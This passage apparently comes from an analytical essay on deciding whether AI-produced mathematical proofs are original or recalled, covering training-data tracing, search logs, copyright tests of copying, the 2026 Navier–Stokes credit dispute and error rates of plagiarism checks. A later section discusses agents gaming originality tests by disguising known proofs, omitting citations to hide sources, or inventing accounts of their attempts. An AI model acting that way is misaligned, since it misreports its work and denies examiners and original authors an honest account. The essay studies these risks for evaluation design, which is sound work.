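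We would expect this from a solver that recalls techniques and applies them. But the questions were about school topics such as the slope of a line, which require little beyond applying the technique. The five million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so the exact answer could have been in a document outside the sample.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) ranked the whole 160-billion-token training set of an 8-billion-parameter model instead of sampling from it. Their method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding the passages that affected the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. An examiner who finds a published solution in the training data therefore can't assume that the model's proof came from it. One who finds influential documents still has to read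 them to see whether they contain a finished solution or only its components.

### Joining two facts

Laboratory experiments can control exactly what a model has seen. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained language models on facts about invented people, such as whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. They then asked the models where the first person's spouse was born. No training document contained both facts, so a model that answered reliably had to combine them itself, which is about the smallest integration step possible.

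The models could usually say where a person's spouse was born when they wrote out their reasoning, first naming the spouse and then the birthplace. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they knew each fact separately. They did much better if both facts had appeared in the same document. The same researchers later found that models could sometimes answer immediately if one of the two facts was a real one they had learned in their original training.

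This is encouraging for examiners, because if a model can't combine two facts silently, it has to do so in its written reasoning, where they can see it. But these models were from 2024, and stronger ones may need to write less. The question also specified which facts to combine, whereas someone solving the divisibility problem has to work that out.

### What an agent looked up

Agents that search the web leave a record of what they consulted. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) examined the logs of search agents on three popular benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents had found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

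To test whether an agent relied on a page it found through search, researchers can block the page and run the agent again. This takes very little compute compared with retraining a model. But the agent may still find the same answer on another site or recall it from training.

*From Solvers to Research* argues that people assessing AI mathematics should examine the whole recorded process, including the tools, the intermediate results and what humans contributed. The organisers of First Proof's second batch came close to this by requiring every system to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning, and by publishing the logs.

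If an agent visited a page that contains the solution, that is very strong evidence of exposure, and copying often shows in what the agent writes next. The lack of a visit is much weaker evidence that the agent worked the solution out, because the model may have learned it in training, as Feng and colleagues suspected with Erdős problem 1089. Records of a model's reasoning can also show reliance on earlier work that the finished paper leaves out, as with OpenAI's proof about charged particles.

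### Access and similarity

Courts have long had to decide whether someone copied a work when there is no record of the copying. In Arnstein v. Porter (1946), a case about songs by Cole Porter, a US appeals court explained that a jury may infer copying from access to the earlier work and similarity between the two works. If there is no evidence of access, the similarity must be so striking that it rules out independent creation.

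A person can copy something without realizing it. In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A language model that reproduces a proof without being able to name its source is copying in much the same way.

This kind of inference needs adjusting for AI systems. A songwriter has heard only some songs, so evidence of access narrows the field. A model may have trained on almost any published proof, so most of the weight falls on similarity. How much similarity proves depends on how often independent solvers would produce the same thing:

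odds of copying afterwards = odds beforehand × P(similar if copied) / P(similar if independent).

Suppose an examiner initially sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a solver copied, and assumes that a copy would certainly look similar. If only one independent solver in 20 would choose the same method, similarity multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance of copying to 69%. If half of all independent solvers would choose it, the odds double and the chance rises to 18%.

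Arbitrary details are therefore better evidence of copying or recall than good ideas are. Examples include Rural's fictitious telephone listings, as well as Schwartz's labels B, T, D and H and his term "bends", which appeared in some of the AI solutions to the Möbius band problem. Any strong solver may come up with the same good idea, but has little reason to choose the same letters.

Copyright law's way of inferring copying is more useful here than the protection it offers. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so someone could prove that an AI company copied a mathematical idea and still have no copyright claim. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) applies this limit on copyright to unpublished research.

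### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, mathematicians had to weigh access and similarity in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. One accepted way to settle it is to find a blowup while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

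Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct blowups by combining infinitely many layers of fluid motion. By 2023 it worked for a version of the Euler equations, but it required a force that wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended this work to a smooth force and had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and announced the result late on 7 September. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem, also with a smooth force.

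Buckmaster suspected that the timing and the method were connected. News of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI before it started, and he knew of hardly anyone else trying to use a smooth force. He also said the two had put all their drafts into Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

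According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including versions with a smooth force. The agents could read a cached copy of the internet. They first solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and had solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the start.

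OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs "differ significantly". At first it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

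The two accounts agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour. Even that was a small hint that such problems were within reach, though a rumour of a solution does not supply a method. The accounts disagree about access to the mathematics. OpenAI's later statement covers two months, which is long enough to include the August breakthrough and the drafts that mattered most, but not the drafts from earlier in the year.

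Access through training might also depend on Buckmaster's account type. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that it was unclear whether he used Codex as an individual or under an institutional agreement. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* says OpenAI trains on data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on data from business accounts.

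Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof was quite different. But Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested in papers that OpenAI cites.

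Two solvers who start from the same papers are likely to end up with similar methods, so a common source makes similarity much weaker evidence of copying. The choice of a smooth force is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had assigned agents to every version of the problem. Terence Tao also wrote at the time that experts now widely expected a blowup of this kind to be possible, in the post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* on the blog What's new.

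To get further, someone would have to look for details that the two proofs share and the older papers lack. This is harder than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone comparing methods would therefore have to examine both. (In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports, but that has no bearing on what OpenAI's model had seen in September.)

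The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's model drew on the pair's drafts, and the published papers explain the similarity well enough. But only OpenAI can inspect the records behind its denial, such as which user data went into training, and outsiders can't run a removal test because they can't retrain the model.

Even if the model had learned from those drafts, it would not necessarily have reused a finished solution. Buckmaster and Alpöge's completed proof was about fluids without friction, and according to Quanta Magazine, even a tiny amount of friction profoundly changes how a fluid behaves. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, which would have brought a reader closer to solving the full equations. Under the reuse rule, either proof would probably count as a very valuable component, and the agents would still have had to get from there to the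 full equations themselves. Buckmaster and Alpöge would then have a strong claim to credit, and a fair complaint about what happened to their unpublished work, whether or not the model worked out the last step itself.

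## Turning the rule into a test for AI agents

The Navier–Stokes dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as copying or which records to keep. An examiner testing an agent can decide both in advance. The most defensible test combines a comparison with earlier work, a baseline solver and the agent's records.

### The parts of the test

Before the agent sees the problem, the examiner fixes five things.

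1. *A dated reference library.* *FrontierMath Erdős* gave its agents a snapshot of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, with no internet connection. An examiner can use such a snapshot for comparison too.
2. *A baseline solver with a fixed budget.* The examiner names an exact model version or a kind of person, the number of attempts, and the limit for each attempt.
3. *The permitted components.* The agent may use anything in the library that isn't a finished solution. An item counts as a finished solution if the baseline solver, given that item, solves the problem in at least half of its attempts.
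4. *A standard of sameness.* The examiner lists the choices in known solutions that the baseline can't make from general components alone. A new solution matches an old one if it makes all of those choices the same way. A lower threshold would catch more partial borrowing but accuse more honest solvers.
5. *The records.* These cover the agent's searches and reasoning, its training cutoff, and everything people told it.

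Once the solution has proved correct, the examiner compares it with the finished solutions in the library. If it matches none, and no person made the hard choices for the agent, the verdict is *own work*. If it matches one, the verdict depends on the records: *reuse* if they show that the agent drew on the earlier solution, *own work* if they rule this out, and *undecided* if they do neither.

The third part determines whether the lemma that two of the chosen numbers must have the same odd part counts as a finished solution. It does if the baseline can solve the divisibility problem from that lemma, whatever the lemma's author called it.

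### Running the three solvers through it

The divisibility problem is useless as a test if the baseline is a leading 2026 model. The model would almost certainly find the boxes from the pigeonhole principle alone, so there would be no hard choice to compare. The baseline could instead be a beginner with one hour, who can't find the boxes but can adapt a proof about powers of 2 to powers of 3.

| Solver | Comparison with the library | Records | Verdict |
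|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Matches the textbook proof | Several false starts, but its training data probably contained the proof | Undecided |
| Reciter | Matches the textbook proof | It recognised the problem and wrote out the proof at once | Reuse |
| Translator | Matches the proof for powers of 2, which the baseline can adapt | It went through the old proof line by line | Reuse |

The assembler worked out the solution itself but still doesn't pass. The examiner can't accept its false starts as proof, because a reciter could invent them. A reciter that didn't mention recognising the problem would also get an undecided verdict. On a textbook problem, then, the test separates the two only if the reciter reveals that it recognised the problem or the examiner can run a removal test.

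The test is more informative when the problem is new. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, describes a problem about how many different totals k whole numbers produce when added h at a time, with repeats allowed. For h = 2, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 give five totals, while 0, 1 and 3 give six. The problem is to find how large the numbers must be to achieve every possible count. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a construction in which the size of the numbers grew exponentially with k. ChatGPT reduced this to a fixed power of k for any given h.

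Rajagopal's construction used powers of 4, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, because four copies of one power add up to the next, which produces a controlled number of coincidences. ChatGPT instead took numbers u whose totals almost never coincide, and also included 4u for each one. Each pair u and 4u gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0. Mathematicians have long known how to keep the numbers u fairly small.

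In a guest section of the post, Rajagopal calls an earlier, smaller improvement by ChatGPT a routine modification of his work. He says he would have been proud to find the later idea after a week or two, and that it is completely original as far as he can tell, although the proof around it closely follows his own. With Rajagopal as the baseline, the smaller improvement counts as reuse under the test. The larger one seems to count as ChatGPT's own work, because the choice of new sets was not in his paper.

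The records complicate that second verdict. Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero. But Rajagopal, who didn't know the answer, had asked ChatGPT through Gowers whether smaller sets could behave like the powers. Narrowing the problem to that question is part of the integration step. Gowers reports that ChatGPT had also speculated about what a better bound would need, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing Rajagopal did.

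### AI as the baseline

In August 2026, two researchers proposed using AI as the baseline for human work. In *Using ai to certify novelty*, a post on the blog Thoughts, the computer scientist Emanuele Viola suggests that authors state that AI could not prove their results. They could share a conversation showing a model's failed attempt as evidence that the result is new, or at least not trivial.

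Viola connects this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Viola calls a work banal if that length is small given everything else that already exists. The divisibility proof is banal because a short program can copy it from a textbook.

Taken literally, the definition counts far too many results as banal. A short program could check all possible Lean proofs in order of length and print the first one that proves a given theorem. It might run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. Viola admits that the definition is impractical and thinks language models could be a practical substitute. A model with a budget is better than the original definition for this purpose because the budget limits how long the search can last.

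Patent lawyers had already discussed a similar baseline. In *Everything Is Obvious*, the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that once researchers in a field routinely use inventive machines, an invention should count as obvious if a standard machine can reproduce it easily enough. Abbott says the test needs a limit, since a machine producing semi-random output might eventually recreate anything. For example, a machine designing an industrial catalyst might get all the public data and one day to work. Abbott expects the test to make patent decisions more predictable and raise the standard to a sensible level. The patent law blog Written Description (2018) doubted that either benefit was clear.

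Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure that a model can't solve a problem. In runs outside its main benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* let GPT-6 Astra try many problems more than once, and the model proved Erdős problem 548 in one of three attempts. If its true success rate is one third, a single attempt would fail two times out of three, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time, and ten would all fail less than 2% of the time. An author who shares one failed conversation therefore offers weak evidence, especially since the author chose the prompt and could have tried several before finding one that failed.

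The test's result also depends on the baseline's budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384. With a $300 limit on the baseline, the test would have classed the solution as beyond the baseline's reach. Dollar limits can also be applied wrongly. The software first calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so attempts that stopped at "$300" had actually cost $545 to $572. An examiner should fix the amount of computation, because prices change.

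A baseline may also solve the problem differently from the agent. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, seem to contain three distinct arguments. Its success shows that the problem was within reach, but not that any particular solution was routine.

### Subtracting what AI can do

Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University, goes further than Viola in *Evaluating mathematical merit*. Guo would give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author worked it out by hand. The author would keep credit for indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.

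This proposal's best feature is that it applies the same baseline to every paper. Guo argues that evaluators shouldn't try to detect hidden AI use from prose style, because nobody can do it reliably. Under the shared baseline, authors gain nothing by hiding AI use, since the evaluator subtracts the same components whether or not they disclose it.

Subtraction works badly when the parts depend on each other. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, gives the example of a person who reduces a problem to a simpler one, so that an AI system can prove a lemma the person then uses to finish. Suppose a model can find the reduction when given the lemma, and the lemma when given the reduction, but can find neither from scratch. An evaluator who tests the parts one at a time will subtract both and give the author no credit, although no AI system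 could have produced the proof.

The evaluator can avoid this by removing components from the model's input in the order the author found them, or by asking the model for the whole proof. Neither method gives an exact percentage of the work done by humans, but *From Formulation to Articulation* describes such percentages as extremely difficult to calculate and unnecessary.

Guo's method and the reuse rule also measure different things. A student who spends a month finding a proof that AI can reproduce has done original problem solving, but under Guo's method the proof itself earns no research credit, which is reasonable for a journal but not for an examination.

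### A standard that rises with every model

Gowers similarly concluded in May 2026 that to contribute to mathematics, people will now have to prove something that language models can't. But he added that students can use models too, so a student's task is to work with a model to prove something it can't prove alone. He was also unsure how far this applies beyond problem-centred fields such as combinatorics.

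*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how quickly such a standard changes. In its main benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and no other model solved any. When researchers repeated the attempts, Astra solved problem 74 in all six and problem 126 in all four. A human proof of either problem would have exceeded the baseline set by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but not the one set by GPT-6 Astra. Gowers (2026) expected his own assessment of AI systems to date just as fast, and in August he addressed *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* to readers "in the distant future (a month from now, say)".

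Abbott extends this argument to suggest that every invention may one day be obvious to commonly used computers. He thinks this would be acceptable for patents, because society would no longer need to reward people for inventing. But it would be a problem for anyone testing AI agents, because a test that no agent can pass doesn't distinguish between them.

The remedy is to date the baseline as well as the library. The examiner should state, for example, that a step was beyond GPT-5.6 Sol with $300 in August 2026, which remains true when a better model arrives. Repeating the test requires the same version of the model, which the company may withdraw. Somani recorded only general names such as "gpt-5" for the models that judged proofs in the PriorProof study, so nobody can repeat that comparison exactly. A model with downloadable weights is safer because the examiner can keep a copy.

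Abbott also notes that if the market leader's machine sets the standard, that machine's own inventions are more likely to look obvious than a competitor's. He suggests using several leading machines and refusing a patent only if the invention is obvious to all of them. The problem is worse when an examiner uses an agent's own model as the baseline. With equal budgets, the baseline will usually be able to do whatever the agent did, so the agent could pass only with lucky solutions. An older model or a panel of several models gives agents a common standard that they can exceed.

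The agent's own model is still useful in a removal test. If the model finds the integration step, this counts in the agent's favour when an examiner suspects that the agent recited its solution, although under Guo's method the same result would count against a human who had found that step.

### How often the test would be wrong

Suppose a fifth of solutions are copied, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 solutions, the results are:

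| | Copied | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |

About 3% of the passed solutions are copied (20 of 740), but about 31% of the flagged solutions are honest (80 of 260). The test is therefore quite good for producing a clean collection of solutions, but a flag is quite weak proof that a particular agent copied. If only 2% of solutions were copied, 84% of the flagged ones would be honest (98 of 116).

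A fifth is a plausible share for some systems. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents, mostly proposals about language processing. In 12 of them (24%), the experts found extensive unacknowledged borrowing, which the source papers' authors then confirmed. The documents came from 2024 models, and the rate may differ in mathematics.

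A 90% detection rate is harder to justify. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write deliberately plagiarised versions of 480 papers. GPT-4o recognised 89% of them when given the source paper and 68.5% when it had to search for the source, so finding the right earlier paper was harder than recognising the similarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3% when it had to search, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 it was given.

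Newer checks do better under easier conditions. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. Their system, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims, finds the closest earlier claims, and has a language model judge the whole comparison. It rejected 367 of the 380 disguised versions (97%) and only 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that researchers later published at least in part.

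The following table applies these rates to 1,000 solutions, 200 of them copied. Gupta and Pruthi did not measure false alarms, so the 10% false-alarm rate in their rows is an assumption.

| Check | Copies caught | Honest work flagged | Copied among passed | Honest among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% | 10% | 8% | 37% |
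| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 1.5% | 1% | 6% |

ClaimNov's figures would probably be worse in practice. Liu and colleagues put each source paper in a pool of at most 20, so the system did not have to find it among millions. When they removed the source, ClaimNov still rejected 18 of the 380 disguises, a false-alarm rate of almost 5%. The same model wrote the disguises and made the final judgment, which may have helped it. They tested proposals for AI research rather than proofs. A newer model may have trained on the source papers, so testing one requires new data.

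Liu and colleagues also tested a version of ClaimNov that failed a proposal if any central claim appeared in earlier work. It caught every disguise but rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published, which is roughly what happens when an examiner bans known components. The normal version passed 91 of 100 new proposals into which they had inserted one contribution from an earlier paper. It judged these proposals by their other content, as the reuse rule requires.

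None of these checks can tell a copy from an independent rediscovery, which is why the test needs an undecided verdict. In the example with 260 flagged solutions, the examiner could run a second check with the same error rates on the flagged ones and return "reuse" only if both checks agree:

1. Of the 180 copied solutions, the second check also flags 162.
2. Of the 80 honest ones, it also flags 8.
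3. The verdict is reuse for these 170 solutions, of which only 5% are honest.
4. The other 90 solutions, 18 copied and 72 honest, remain undecided.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two comparisons with the same library would both flag an honest solver who happened to find the standard proof. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the search log or a removal test.

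### What an agent learns from being tested

A test that works on today's agents may stop working once developers reward agents for passing it. Gangloff quotes Terence Tao's warning that AI companies' financial incentives make mathematics particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it a target.

An agent that needs to look original could disguise the usual proof of the divisibility theorem. It could call each box a "chain" and any set of numbers in which none divides another an "antichain", then cite Dilworth's theorem, which relates chains and antichains. The proof needs only the trivial half of that theorem, that an antichain has at most one number from each chain. The proof would still be correct and would use a rarer theorem, but the idea would be the same. A score based on unusual components, such as PriorProof's, would probably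 rise. Somani warns that AI-written proofs may contain more detours than the ones in Mathlib.

Disguised wording can appear even when nobody rewards it. Gupta and Pruthi describe an AI-written proposal whose method matched a published paper part by part, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The proposal had passed the system's own plagiarism check. It had also passed expert reviewers in an earlier study, who were judging novelty rather than looking for a source. The plagiarism check discarded only about 1% of proposals, so it can't have put much pressure on the system to disguise its sources. Training an agent against a stricter check could create far more pressure.

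An agent can also avoid attention by leaving out citations, because examiners can use a citation to find the source. Suppose an agent's own work earns 1 point and a detected copy earns 0. If the test catches 90% of copies, an agent that hides its source can expect 0.1 points. If disclosed reuse also earns 0, hiding the source is the better choice unless the test catches every copy. Disclosure is better only if it earns more than 0.1 points, or more than 0.49 if the test catches only 51% of copies. Heavy penalties for flagged solutions would also discourage hiding, but in the first example 31% of those penalties would fall on honest work.

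The test could also lead an agent to avoid the best method because other people have used it. A short standard proof might be flagged because it resembles many earlier ones, so the agent might write a longer, stranger proof that avoids the flag but is less useful to a mathematician who wants to understand the result.

Developers can reduce these problems by keeping the test out of training and using it only to measure finished agents. Liu and colleagues suggest that a check like ClaimNov could serve as a training reward, because it doesn't penalise work that builds on earlier results. Somani advises against using PriorProof's scores as the only reward until there are much stronger tests for gaming. This caution seems right for both systems, since Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on disguises produced by a model that had not been trained to defeat it.

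If a developer does reward originality, the reward should also cover correctness, clarity and honest attribution. Examiners can also remove detours before comparing proofs, use new problems, and give partial credit for disclosed reuse. These measures don't completely remove the incentive to hide sources, because an agent that hides a source well still gets credit for work it did not do.

### Questioning the agent

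An examiner could skip the comparison and question the agent about its solution. For the divisibility problem, good questions include why n numbers are not enough, what changes if 3 replaces 2, and why odd parts don't help find two numbers with no common factor. An agent that can't answer probably doesn't understand its own proof.

Good answers show that the agent understands the proof, but not where the proof came from. A reciter who has understood the textbook can answer all three questions, perhaps better than an assembler who has just stumbled on the boxes. Asking how the agent found the proof doesn't help much either, because models often leave out what influenced them. Guo would give modest credit for a clear account of failed attempts, but an agent can make up such an account.

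Even the people who supervise a model may not know how it found a step. ChatGPT improved a bound by Melvyn Nathanson in 17 minutes by replacing the powers of 2 in his construction with a more efficient set. Gowers thinks this replacement is obvious only after someone rewrites Nathanson's argument to show that the powers are there, and he can't tell whether ChatGPT rewrote it that way.

Questioning the agent is most useful to someone who will rely on it later, such as an engineer who needs it to adapt a proof to new conditions. It matters very little to that person whether the agent first read the proof in a book.

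### Requiring disclosure

Another option is to let agents reuse anything, provided they say what they used. This suits journals and readers, who need to assign credit and check the work. *From Formulation to Articulation* favours disclosing what people and AI systems each did and which substantial parts were developed with AI. Guo would list the functions AI performed, such as searching the literature, repairing a proof or drafting the text.

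Claims about what AI can do need further details. In the lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) turns the claim that AI tools will be able to do research into a template, with blanks for the cost, the amount of human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the work. *FrontierMath Erdős* draws on this lecture to list what announcements often leave out: failed attempts, costs, human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

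OpenAI's release of October 2026 supplied some of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that the company reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems and called 63% of these full solutions, a success rate of roughly 6%. But only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. If one of the others matched an earlier solution, an outside examiner usually couldn't decide whether it counted as original.

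Disclosure also depends on what the agent can report. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models for proposals with citations, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. Examiners should therefore rely mainly on what software can record, such as prompts, searches and files opened, and use the agent's own list of influences as a supplement.

### Limiting access beforehand

For measuring ability, the best alternative is to keep finished solutions away from the agent. *FrontierMath Erdős* did this by choosing open problems and cutting off the agent's internet access. The examiner then has much less need to decide whether two proofs are the same.

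A library that ends in 2022 also lacks four years of new lemmas and techniques, although a model may have learned some of them in training. The loss may be small for now, because giving agents the literature snapshot made no difference to their accuracy on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. The limits also don't remove every borderline case. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

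Restricting access makes little sense for a customer who only wants a correct answer, and it comes too late for a proof that someone has already announced. A problem also loses its value for later tests once somebody publishes a solution, because future models may train on that solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* therefore suggests removing problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.
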